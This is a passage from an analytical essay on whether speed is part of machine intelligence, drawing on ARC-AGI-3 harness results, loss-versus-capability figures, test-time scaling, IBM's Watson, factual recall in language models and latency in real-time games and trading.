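| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, raising the effort from medium to maximum added 24 points to the score and cut the cost by 46%. ARC Prize explains that the model solved the games in fewer actions when it thought harder, so it needed fewer calls and fewer tokens overall. With o3, by contrast, a higher score cost vastly more. Dollars are only a rough guide to the number of operations, but the lower cost here clearly points to less computation over the whole game.

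Other recent results also show higher scores at lower cost. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into an Intelligence Index. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 in November, matching the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. The larger GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points more than GPT-6 Astra, second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

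Most of Sol's saving comes from its lower price per token. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of what OpenAI charged for GPT-6 Astra. If Sol had used as many tokens of each kind, each task would have cost 20% as much. The 15% figure suggests that it used about a quarter fewer, although discounts for stored input could also explain some of the difference. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also reports better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. The first reasoning models were new mainly because they used longer chains, but newer models can do better with shorter ones.

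### Does the setup count as method?

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup and 100% in the adapted one. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% and 97.5%. The setups differed in the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Each model had the same parameters in both setups and presumably ran on the same kind of chip.

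In the standard setup, the only things the model carries from one request to the next are the notes it chooses to write. The adapted setup also preserves the model's internal reasoning and condenses long conversations. The standard setup is a bit like making a chess player forget everything after each move except what is on a notepad. People normally keep their train of thought between moves, so the lower score from the standard setup isn't obviously the truer measure of the model's ability. ARC Prize uses that setup because it treats every company's model alike, which makes it useful for comparing models.

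The harness belongs under algorithmic quality because it is a method that produced more correct answers from the same or less computation. Extra computation can't explain the gain, since every run in the adapted setup cost less than every run in the standard one. Outside information can't explain it either, because the reasoning the harness preserves is the model's own.

Speed improved as well, but only as a side effect. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that GPT-6 Astra solved in both setups, the adapted setup used 49% fewer tokens and ran about 3.66 times as fast. The extra speed earned no points directly because the games pause until the player acts, much like the environments in Legg and Hutter's formula.

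Constantin's title overstates the harness's role by giving it all the credit. A harness that preserves reasoning can help only if the model's reasoning is useful. In the same standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, so the model mattered a great deal.

The results also suggest that the harness and extra thinking partly substitute for each other. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra still scored 96.7% in the adapted setup. Raising the effort could therefore add at most 3.3 points there, while it added 24 in the standard setup. The benefit of extra thinking on this test thus depends on the harness, partly because no score can exceed 100%. A harder test might show that extra thinking still helps a model with a good memory.

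### Equal loss, unequal ability

In November and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published figures that show how far a model's ability can change without better pretraining. OpenAI's figures cover 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) explains that OpenAI measured the models' loss on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training. Anthropic compared such losses with scores on its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The figures below come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report.

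| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(The two companies' losses are not comparable with each other.)

GPT-4o and o3 predict text almost equally well. Their losses correspond to a typical probability for the correct next token of 40.5% for GPT-4o and 40.6% for o3, compared with 41.6% for GPT-4.5. Yet o3 scored 22 points more than GPT-4o and 12 more than GPT-4.5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 in November 2026, about 27 points above o3.

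When GPT-4.5 came out, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned users that it "isn't a reasoning model and won't crush benchmarks" (quoted in *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big*). OpenAI did report better general knowledge. That is roughly what one would expect if, as Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) says, pretraining gives a model knowledge and later training lets the model access it.

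These figures call for some caution. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and that a change in how models split text into tokens may distort comparisons between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Loss on code might also miss improvements in other subjects. But a 22-point difference at nearly the same loss is hard to explain as measurement error, and the three Claude models show the same pattern on a smaller scale.

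Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. That date is a statistical estimate and falls some months before o1's release, so reasoning models may not have caused all of the change.

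Loss has fallen quickly again since early 2026. Cotra and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's losses have fallen about seven times as fast since February as they did from 2022 to 2025. According to 机器之心, capability scores have not accelerated to the same degree. In the earlier period, ability rose with little change in loss, so neither measure can substitute for the other.

### What reinforcement learning added

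At least four things changed between GPT-4o and o3. OpenAI used more training compute, because reinforcement learning requires the model to attempt problems an enormous number of times. The finished model used more test-time compute, because it had learned to write long chains of thought. It also used that compute better, because training rewarded habits that led to correct answers, such as checking a result or abandoning a failed approach. Finally, the training problems and their scores gave it information that ordinary text did not.

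The second and third changes are especially hard to separate. If GPT-4o had to write as many tokens per question as o3, much of the extra text would probably be repetition, because GPT-4o wasn't trained to use it. If o3 were limited to GPT-4o's usual number of tokens, it would have too few to use most of the habits it had learned. OpenAI hasn't published such an experiment, but suppose, to use invented numbers, that each change alone gained 3 points and the two together gained 22. The other 16 points would come from combining them. As with the mixture-of-experts example, arithmetic gives no reason to credit that shared gain to the method or to the computation.

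The published scores have a similar gap because they include no model with both GPT-4.5's pretraining and o3's reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5, which had better pretraining, scored 10 points higher than GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o. If the gains simply added, a model with both would have scored 159. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.5 has a similar loss to GPT-4.5, but GPT-5.5 came much later and its reinforcement learning had presumably improved as well, so its score can't show whether the gains add.

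There is some reason to expect more than 159. A newsletter by tmychow, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, cites evidence from open-source projects that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining compute. If so, the two stages reinforce each other, as new logic solvers and new computers did.

Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that other techniques mostly harness the intelligence a model gains from being trained to predict a very large amount of text. In a reply quoted by Faisal, Anthropic's chief scientist, Kaplan, emphasises that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability "but not an upper bound".

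Both can be right. If reinforcement learning only drew out GPT-4o's latent abilities, it would still count as a large gain in algorithmic quality, because nobody could get those answers from GPT-4o at a reasonable cost. But Pachocki's position implies that pretraining limits the gain, and the equal-loss comparisons can't test that because they don't show how much further OpenAI could have pushed o3.

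The boundary between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends partly on how companies label their training. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that if companies agreed to limit pretraining, they could add far more reinforcement learning to a smaller model, or even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

### Thinking for longer than in training

How much a model gains from extra test-time compute may depend on how much compute it used per task in training. *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of models. Some improve only up to that amount, while others keep improving beyond it, an ability Tillman calls "compute extrapolation".

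Suppose the longest chains in a model's reinforcement learning were 100,000 tokens. A model of the first kind improves as its limit rises to 100,000 tokens, but raising the limit further, even to a million or a billion, does not help. A model of the second kind keeps improving beyond 100,000. Tillman thinks that o1 and R1, an early reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, were probably of the first kind. Tillman also thinks that companies began to achieve compute extrapolation only in the year before November 2026, and perhaps only in some fields.

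A single unusually long task in training shouldn't count as the limit, because a model is unlikely to learn much from one task. Tillman therefore sets the limit at N operations per task, where tasks that use no more than N account for 99% of the training compute. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N. The ceiling is the multiple of N at which improvement stops. A model that improves up to 20N has a ceiling of 20. The slope, p, compares the improvement beyond N with what the earlier trend would have predicted:

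performance at C operations = f(N) + p × (f(C) − f(N))

Here f is the curve fitted to results below N. If a model scores 60% at N, the curve predicts 70% at 10N, and the model scores 65%, the slope at that point is 0.5. A slope of 1 means the extra computation improves the score as much as the curve predicts, and a slope of 0 means it doesn't improve the score at all.

Compute extrapolation illustrates how a model's method determines how much it gains from more computation. Two models might both score 60% with 100,000 tokens, but with a million tokens, one might still score 60% while the other scores 75%. In a test that stopped at 100,000 tokens, their methods would look equally good. The better model's advantage at the 75% level can't be expressed as a multiple of compute, because the other model never reaches that score.

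Tillman expects the limit on what more computation can achieve to be high where a model can easily recognise that it is making progress, as in mathematics and computer security. This fits the calculation for repeated attempts, where the quality of the checker limited what extra attempts could achieve. It also suggests that results from mathematics may be a poor guide to work where it is hard to tell a better draft from a worse one. Outsiders have trouble testing the idea because companies don't publish how much compute their models used per task in training.

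### Weak models and hard problems

More computation helps little when a model has almost no chance of solving a problem on any one attempt. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts needs seven attempts for a better-than-even chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds once in a million needs about 700,000. A perfect checker could identify a correct answer from either model, but only the first is likely to produce one with a reasonable amount of computation.

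In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues compared a small language model that used extra test-time compute with one 14 times larger, keeping total computation equal. The small model could outperform the larger one on mathematics problems that it sometimes solved without the extra compute. On the hardest problems, extra test-time compute helped very little, and using the computation for a larger model worked better.

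Weak models have a similar difficulty in learning to think for longer. If every attempt at a problem fails and gets the same score, reinforcement learning has no better attempts to strengthen. The newsletter by tmychow quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on an earlier kind of reinforcement learning that used human ratings. Amodei said models were made larger because they "weren't smart enough" for that training to work.

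## Factual questions: Watson on Jeopardy! and recall in language models

A system can't work out who won a particular engineering award in 2010 by reasoning alone, as it could solve a logic puzzle. It must have stored the fact or be able to look it up. Factual questions are therefore a good test of whether speed is part of intelligence or only a resource.

### How Watson answered a clue

*Jeopardy!* is an American quiz show in which three contestants race to answer clues on almost any subject and lose money for wrong answers. IBM built a computer system called Watson to play it. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, recalls that Watson beat two human champions on 14 January 2011, after almost four years of work.

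Watson had no internet access during play. It searched its own collection of encyclopedias, dictionaries, news articles and literary works, which IBM had expanded with related passages from the web. The account by Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, comes down to four stages:

1. Question analysis. Watson works out what kind of thing the clue asks for, such as a country or a chess manoeuvre, and splits complicated clues into parts.
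2. Candidate answers. Several kinds of search run on the collection, and Watson extracts a few hundred possible answers from the results. For about 85% of clues, the right answer is among the top 250. Later stages can't rescue the other 15%.
3. Evidence scoring. A quick filter keeps about 100 candidates. Watson searches again for passages that mention each candidate together with the words of the clue, and more than 50 scoring programs rate what it finds.
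4. Confidence. A statistical model, trained on old clues with known answers, combines the scores, ranks the candidates and estimates the probability that the top one is right. Watson tries to answer only if that probability is high enough.

One clue read, "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and a search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974." A program that counts shared words gives Ford and Nixon almost the same score. A program that analyses the grammar gives Nixon a higher score because he received the pardon. For another clue, about a man who became a tax collector in 1594, a program that compares dates rejected Thoreau, who was born in 1817, leaving Cervantes.

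### Better methods first, more processors later

IBM's records separate accuracy from speed unusually well because the engineers worked on accuracy first. *Making Watson fast*, by Epstein, Schor and colleagues, reports that the engineers largely ignored speed for about two years.

IBM started with PIQUANT, a question-answering system it had been developing for six years. After four weeks of adaptation, PIQUANT got 13% of 500 *Jeopardy!* clues right. Its documents contained the answers to more than 90% of the clues, and the experiment had no time limit, so neither missing information nor slowness was the main problem.

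| System | Share of clues attempted | Correct among those attempted | Time per clue |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| PIQUANT, adapted | 100% | 13% | No limit |
| Watson, end of 2008 | 70% | About 70% | 2 hours |
| Watson, 2010 | 70% | About 85% | Usually 5 seconds or less |

The first row isn't directly comparable with the others, because Watson could skip the clues it was least sure of. But PIQUANT got only 47% right even on the 5% of clues it was most confident about. Nearly all of this improvement came from better methods, and the largest part came while Watson still needed two hours per clue.

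IBM then divided the work among many processors. The finished system used about 2,300 cores to answer each clue and took less than three seconds on average, compared with one to two hours on a single core. That is a speed-up of about 1,200 to 2,400 times. The whole installation had 2,880 cores in 90 servers (Dow, 2011, *A Hardware & Software Overview*).

The extra processors account for only part of the speed-up. Epstein and colleagues also loaded all the data into fast memory, tuned the searches and had computers analyse the grammar of every document before the game. The grammar analysis had taken over half of the remaining processor time per clue. Doing it in advance took many days on hundreds of processors, but IBM had to do it only once. The chess network that plays without search similarly saves work during the game.

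Large amounts of computation also helped IBM find the better methods. Ferrucci and colleagues ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 hours of processor time each. One processor would have needed about 1,250 years to run them all.

### Did Watson win on reaction time?

Contestants cannot buzz in until the host has finished reading the clue, which takes about three seconds on average. Watson had to find an answer and estimate its confidence in that time. Finishing sooner earned nothing, so speed mattered in this part of the game only as a threshold, much as it does for Dennett. But when several players knew the answer, the quickest on the buzzer got to give it.

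This led to the complaint that Watson won on reaction time rather than knowledge. The complaint has some merit, because a player can win by a large margin without knowing more than the others. Suppose three players each know 70% of the clues, independently of one another. If they are equally quick, each answers about 32% of the clues. If one player is always the fastest to buzz, that player answers 70% and the other two answer about 14% each.

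However, buzzing first only helps a system that usually answers correctly. Suppose a system always buzzes first, gains $1 for each correct answer and loses $1 for each wrong one. Over 100 clues, PIQUANT would lose $74, while Watson would win $28 with its 2008 accuracy and $49 with its 2010 accuracy. Buzzer speed is the same in all three cases, so the improvement comes from better methods of answering.

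IBM measured Watson's accuracy without a buzzer, on more than 2,000 clues that its developers had not seen. Past winners of the show typically answered 40–50% of the clues and got 85–95% of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row, answered 62% and got 92% of those right. By these figures, Watson played at about the level of a champion. But opponents sometimes buzzed first on clues the human winners knew, so the human figures understate how well people would do in a written quiz. Without such a quiz, the match is little evidence that Watson knew more than the two people it beat.

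### How a language model stores a fact

Watson searched stored documents, whereas a language model without a search tool has only its parameters. Suppose the model's training text includes the sentence "The capital of Mongolia is Ulaanbaatar." If the model gives the last word a low probability, training adjusts the parameters to raise that probability slightly. After training on enough sentences of this kind, the model rates "Ulaanbaatar" the most likely continuation of a question that combines "capital" and "Mongolia." Some layers work roughly like a lookup table, detecting a pattern in the input and adding information associated with it.

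Facts don't have separate slots in this table, though. The same parameters help store many different facts, which interfere with one another. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured the effect by asking 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and checking whether the references existed. For 16 dense models, they fitted this formula:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

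P is the number of parameters and S is the number of academic works on the topic, a stand-in for how often it appears in the training text. α, β and γ are numbers estimated from the data, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. On their interpretation, frequent repetition strengthens the signal from a fact, while extra parameters reduce interference from other facts. P and S together explain about 60% of the variation in quality, and the formula has no term for how fast the model runs.

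In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) estimated how much a model can store. They invented up to 20 million people, gave each a random birthday, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work, and trained models on the resulting biographies. Because the facts were random, a model couldn't guess them from general patterns. There were 67,200 possible birthdays, so storing one takes log₂ 67,200, or about 16 bits.

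The models stored about two bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only about one bit after 100 times. At two bits per parameter, storing a birthday takes about eight parameters, and a model with seven billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

The quality of the training text also mattered. When the text contained seven tokens of junk for every useful one, the models' capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures. Adding a marker to the useful text, similar to putting a website's name at the top of each page, reduced the loss to a factor of two. The marker added no facts, but the models learned to prioritize the text that carried it.

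Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later trained models on random data and estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter. This may be compatible with the earlier figure of two bits, because remembering a random sequence is different from storing a fact in a form that can answer a question. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues for measuring how the necessary size of a network changes with the amount of data, instead of giving one figure for bits per parameter.

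### Storage matters more than computation per answer

Mixture-of-experts models can separate storage from computation. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a model with 32 experts used only 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity was only 1.3 times smaller than that of a dense model with the same total number of parameters. It could therefore store nearly nine times as much as a dense model that used the same computation per token.

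The same pattern appears in models that companies have released. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of obscure computer scientists. Among the open models of known size, scores rose about 16 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used for each token explained only 41%. Larger models usually train on more text with more compute, so some of the apparent effect of size is probably due to training.

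Li also found that among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, scores for models of the same size rose by only 0.13 points per month, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. If factual recall had improved as quickly as reasoning per parameter, the gain would have been about 1.3 points a month. The data are still consistent with a gain of up to about four points a year. But the methods that made pretraining much more efficient seem to have done little to help a model of fixed size remember obscure facts.

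### Does thinking for longer help?

More computation per answer greatly improved results in mathematics and puzzles, but the evidence on factual questions is more mixed. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested 14 reasoning models without search tools on three benchmarks. SimpleQA contains short factual questions on many subjects, and FACTS Parametric contains questions that reflect what people commonly want to know. FRAMES has questions that often combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Pablo Picasso died.

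Most of the models gained little or nothing in accuracy from longer thinking. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the three tests. The main exceptions were Google's Gemini 2.5 models, which at the lowest settings often ran out of tokens before they finished thinking.

Longer thinking also produced more false answers in several models. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 mini's rate of false answers rose by over 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens. For gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, the rate rose by 25 points, and 95% of the new false answers were to questions that the model had declined to answer at the lower reasoning setting. Its written reasoning suggests that it became more confident in guesses as it elaborated on them. In one case, it guessed that someone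 had won recognition "maybe in 2005", invented supporting details and ended up fairly sure of the wrong year.

When o3-mini answered each question 15 times and submitted its most common answer, its accuracy did not change. The rate of false answers fell by about five percentage points, mostly because the model more often declined to answer.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a limit on what thinking can achieve. If a model can't consult anything outside itself, its answer cannot contain more information about the truth than the model already has. For a question with m equally likely answers, a standard result called Fano's inequality then gives

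probability of a correct answer ≤ (I + 1) / log₂ m

where I is the number of bits of information the model has about the answer. For one of the invented birthdays, log₂ m is about 16. With no information, a model can be right at most 6% of the time according to this formula (the true figure for a blind guess is 1 in 67,200). With four bits, the limit is 31%. The formula contains neither the length of the reasoning nor its speed.

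But the limit doesn't mean that a model uses all the information it has. Zhao and colleagues also compared models' results with minimal or no thinking to the same models' results with a little thinking. Each cell lists the two figures in that order.

| Model | SimpleQA: correct | SimpleQA: false | FRAMES: correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 24.5% → 14.9% | 14.6% → 64.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 29.1% → 48.1% | 16.9% → 32.8% |
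| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 37.5% → 46.3% | 50.4% → 52.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 48.6% → 33.1% | 8.6% → 18.3% |

GPT-5 doubled its SimpleQA score with an average of only 477 tokens of thinking. Some of this gain came from attempting more questions, but the share of its answers that were correct also rose, from 45% to 74%. Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, gained nothing, as one would expect if it had never stored most of the facts.

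### Facts that a model has stored but can't reach

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model hasn't stored from facts it has stored but can't recall. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text leading up to the answer and asked it to continue. To test recall, they asked four differently worded questions about the fact, two of them in reverse. For example, a model might have stored the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to answer which famous band played its first gig there.

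By this test, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed on roughly a quarter to a third of the facts. Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that reasoning models had stored but could not recall directly, and 5–20% of those they had not stored.

Thinking helped most with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited ones. It could directly recall 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited ones. Thinking added 20 points for the least-visited pages and 11 for the most-visited ones.

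In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two ways that thinking helps a language model answer questions that need no reasoning. One is by providing extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original, and its accuracy on a corrected version of SimpleQA still rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so some of the gain came from the extra computation. The benefit stopped growing at about 2,000 tokens, and longer filler made the results worse.

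Real reasoning worked better than filler because it brought up related facts. The model named the wrong tenth king of Nepal when it answered directly but the right one after listing the earlier kings. When the researchers removed the answer from such lists and gave the remaining facts to the model with thinking switched off, it kept most of the benefit.

This method depends on the related facts being true. On the corrected SimpleQA, 41% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was correct, but only 26% when at least one was false. Hard questions may cause errors in both the reasoning and the answer, but Gekhman and colleagues still found a gap, though a smaller one, when they compared different attempts at the same question.

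These results fit reasonably well with those of Zhao and colleagues. A little thinking can help a model find a fact it has stored. Once it has found the fact or run out of useful associations, more thinking adds little and gives it more chances to reason its way to a wrong answer. Li's results are consistent with this, since thinking added an average of only 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models and nothing for the most obscure facts.

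Researchers still disagree somewhat about how often models fail because they lack the fact. The finding that leading models had stored over 95% of the facts is based on facts from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data. The surrounding text may also have helped the models guess. Missing information probably accounts for a much larger share of failures on more obscure facts.

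### What the benchmark scores measure

Benchmarks that people call "factual" test different abilities. When the model has no search tool, SimpleQA and Li's questions mainly test recall. FRAMES also tests whether the model can combine facts. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert-level academic questions. Many of them need both specialist knowledge and reasoning, so a higher score could come from improvement in either.

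When a model has a search tool, even a simple factual question becomes a test of searching and reading. A model that scores 90% with search and 40% without it can look up answers it doesn't know. Its score with search is a poor measure of how much it has stored.

Li's test is the most recent comparison of recall without search, covering models released up to mid-2026. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 83.4%, GPT-5.5 82.6% and Claude Fable 5 80.5%. GPT-5.5 Pro is meant to think longer than GPT-5.5 but scored only 0.8 points higher, which is further evidence that extra computation adds little to recall. On the most obscure seventh of the questions, the best models got only about 22–28% right.

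A low score doesn't always mean a model knows less. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 61.9%, below the older Opus 4.6 at 73.5%, but it declined to answer much more often. Li's scoring gives "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer. The AGI test that gives speed a tenth of the marks is stricter about false answers. Guessing more can therefore raise a model's score on Li's test and lower it on the AGI test.

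Zhao and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini with and without search on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find. With search, more reasoning raised its accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by over ten percentage points. The extra computation helped only when the model could use it to get new information.

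### What this means for the three views

The resource view is convincing when there is no time limit. Running the same model on faster hardware gives the same answers, apart from small random differences, while more parameters, better training text or access to documents can change them. IBM had made Watson about 240 times faster than it was on *Jeopardy!*, according to SiliconANGLE (2013). That speed-up alone would not have earned Watson any more points in an untimed quiz.

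Under the strong form of the component view, a faster system should get somewhat more untimed questions right, but these results don't support that prediction. The milder form is only that quick answers are an achievement in themselves. *Jeopardy!* does reward quick answers, but that was its designers' choice.

The value of extra computation depends on the rest of the system, as the entanglement view holds. Thinking doubled GPT-5's score on SimpleQA but didn't help Qwen3-14B, and longer thinking helped GPT-5 mini only when it could search. But these results show how the amount of computation interacts with the method and the information available, and they would be the same if every machine ran at half the speed.

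The best argument for speed is that many questions come with a deadline. GPT-5 needed 477 tokens of thinking to double its SimpleQA score. That much thinking takes a third of a second at 1,500 tokens a second, but almost ten seconds at 50, which is too long for a contestant on *Jeopardy!*. Adding more of the slower machines would not solve the problem, because the model has to write its tokens in order. With three seconds per question, the faster machine could get about 41% right, while the slower one might have to answer with little or no thinking and get closer to 20%.

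Fast retrieval also lets a system check more sources. Suppose each source gives the correct date of a treaty 80% of the time, the sources make independent errors, and all the wrong ones give the same wrong date. A system with time for one source is right 80% of the time. If it takes the majority answer from three sources, it is right 90% of the time, and with nine, 98%. Watson also had limited time to check sources, so for the shortest clues it prepared a quick answer without looking for supporting evidence, to have something to offer when the buzzer opened.

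In the treaty example, nine slow computers could check the nine sources as quickly as one fast computer. If all the sources had copied the same mistake, checking more of them wouldn't help at any speed.

Serial speed matters more when one search depends on the result of another. To answer the Pink Floyd question, a system might first look up when Picasso died and then search for the band's albums from that year. If each search takes two seconds, the system will miss a three-second deadline however many computers it has, while one that searches twice as fast will finish in two seconds. But the slower system could also meet the deadline if it used a better method, looking up the year Picasso died and the dates of all the band's albums at the same time and then comparing them.

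## Games and trading in real time: when a late answer is worth less

Watson gained nothing by finding an answer before the buzzer opened. In a moving market or a video game, however, a good decision can lose value or even become a bad one while the machine is still working it out.

Kang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Win Fast or Lose Slow*, put this formally. An agent observes its environment at time t, takes a time Δ to respond, and produces an action a. If the world waits, its total reward is

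r = Σ R(a(t + Δ) | c(t))

Here c(t) is everything the agent had observed when it started thinking, R is the reward for one action, and Σ adds up the rewards for all its actions. If the world keeps moving, the total becomes

r = Σ R(a(t + Δ) | E(t + Δ))

where E(t + Δ) is the state of the environment when the action arrives. The agent has not seen that state and has to act on an older one.

*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the game Snake, in which the snake moves one square every 667 milliseconds. A model chose to turn left, which was safe on the board it was given, but its answer arrived 824 milliseconds later. By then the snake had moved down a square, and the same turn killed it. Slow agents also make fewer decisions per game, so they have fewer chances to correct a mistake. If the game pauses while the agent thinks, E(t + Δ) equals E(t) and the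 delay does no harm, which is why Legg and Hutter's formula can leave out response time.

### Trading and Street Fighter

Kang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on two tasks, varying the numerical precision, which is the number of bits a chip uses for each number in the calculation. Using 8 bits instead of the usual 16 can make a model up to twice as fast with almost no loss of quality. Using 4 bits can make it up to four times as fast, but quality often drops sharply. Their method uses 4 bits only in the layers that tolerate rounding best and 8 bits in the others.

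The trading simulation replays Nvidia and Amazon share prices from 5 August 2024. Each agent starts with $10,000. When the gap between buying and selling prices becomes wide enough, the agents decide what to do, and those that respond sooner get better prices. In the other task, models fight each other in the video game Street Fighter, and each pair plays 40 matches.

| Task | Parameters | Average bits | Latency | Result |
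|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Trading | 14 billion | 7.2 | 713 ms | +26.5% in a day |
| Trading | 14 billion | 8 | 801 ms | +23.1% |
| Trading | 14 billion | 16 | 1,302 ms | +17.2% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 16 | 619 ms | −3.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 7.6 | 386 ms | −7.3% |
| Trading | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −12.9% |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 6.8 | 195 ms | Rating 5.99 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 7.2 | 354 ms | 2.33 |
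| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 8 | 222 ms | 2.19 |
| Street Fighter | 3 billion | 16 | 349 ms | 0.25 |
| Street Fighter | 7 billion | 8 | 394 ms | −0.44 |
| Street Fighter | 1.5 billion | 8 | 142 ms | −1.25 |

(The ratings are not on the chess scale, where a gap of six points would mean almost nothing.)

Reducing the 14-billion-parameter model's precision from 16 bits to 8 comes closest here to changing only speed, and it raised the model's profit from 17.2% to 23.1%. But the 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every speed. Kang and colleagues suggest that answering faster can even increase the losses of a model that makes poor decisions.

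In Street Fighter, a smaller, quicker model does best, though not the quickest one. A character's action takes about 200 milliseconds to complete, so the 1.5-billion-parameter model gained nothing by answering in 142 milliseconds.

The researchers also took the best model for each task and moved more and more of its layers to 4 bits.

| Layers using 4 bits | Trading: latency | Trading: daily yield | Street Fighter: latency | Street Fighter: wins against the 16-bit version |
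|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 801 ms | 23.1% | 222 ms | 72.5% |
| 20% | 713 ms | 26.5% | 207 ms | 77.5% |
| 30% | – | – | 200 ms | 80.0% |
| 40% | 623 ms | 12.9% | 192 ms | 62.5% |
| 60% | 558 ms | 0% | 178 ms | 12.5% |
| 80% | 503 ms | 0% | 153 ms | 0% |

In both tasks, results improve as latency falls, then drop sharply once the model becomes too weak. The drop is far too large to be chance, but the exact position of the peak is uncertain because the rise from 72.5% to 80% is only three matches out of 40.

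The trading profits should not be taken literally, because at 26.5% a day, $10,000 would become more than a million in 20 trading days. Kang and colleagues also chose how quickly the price worsens, and a harsher rule would favour smaller models. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) found that only 47 of 80 studies of trading agents reported how an agent's decisions turned into completed trades, so it is hard to know what a late order would have cost in the rest.

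### Slowing down a model without changing it

Lower precision changes a model's speed and its quality together. A 2024 forum post, *AI alignment via slow substrates early empirical results*, describes a test that changed only the speed. In the test, GPT-3.5 played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, build bases and fight in real time. Software described the game to the model in text and carried out the commands it wrote. GPT-3.5 normally took about 6.2 seconds to respond, and the test added delays of 0% to 500% of that time, in steps of 100%. Out of ten games at each step, the model won 10, 10, 9, 7, 2 and 0 as the delay increased.

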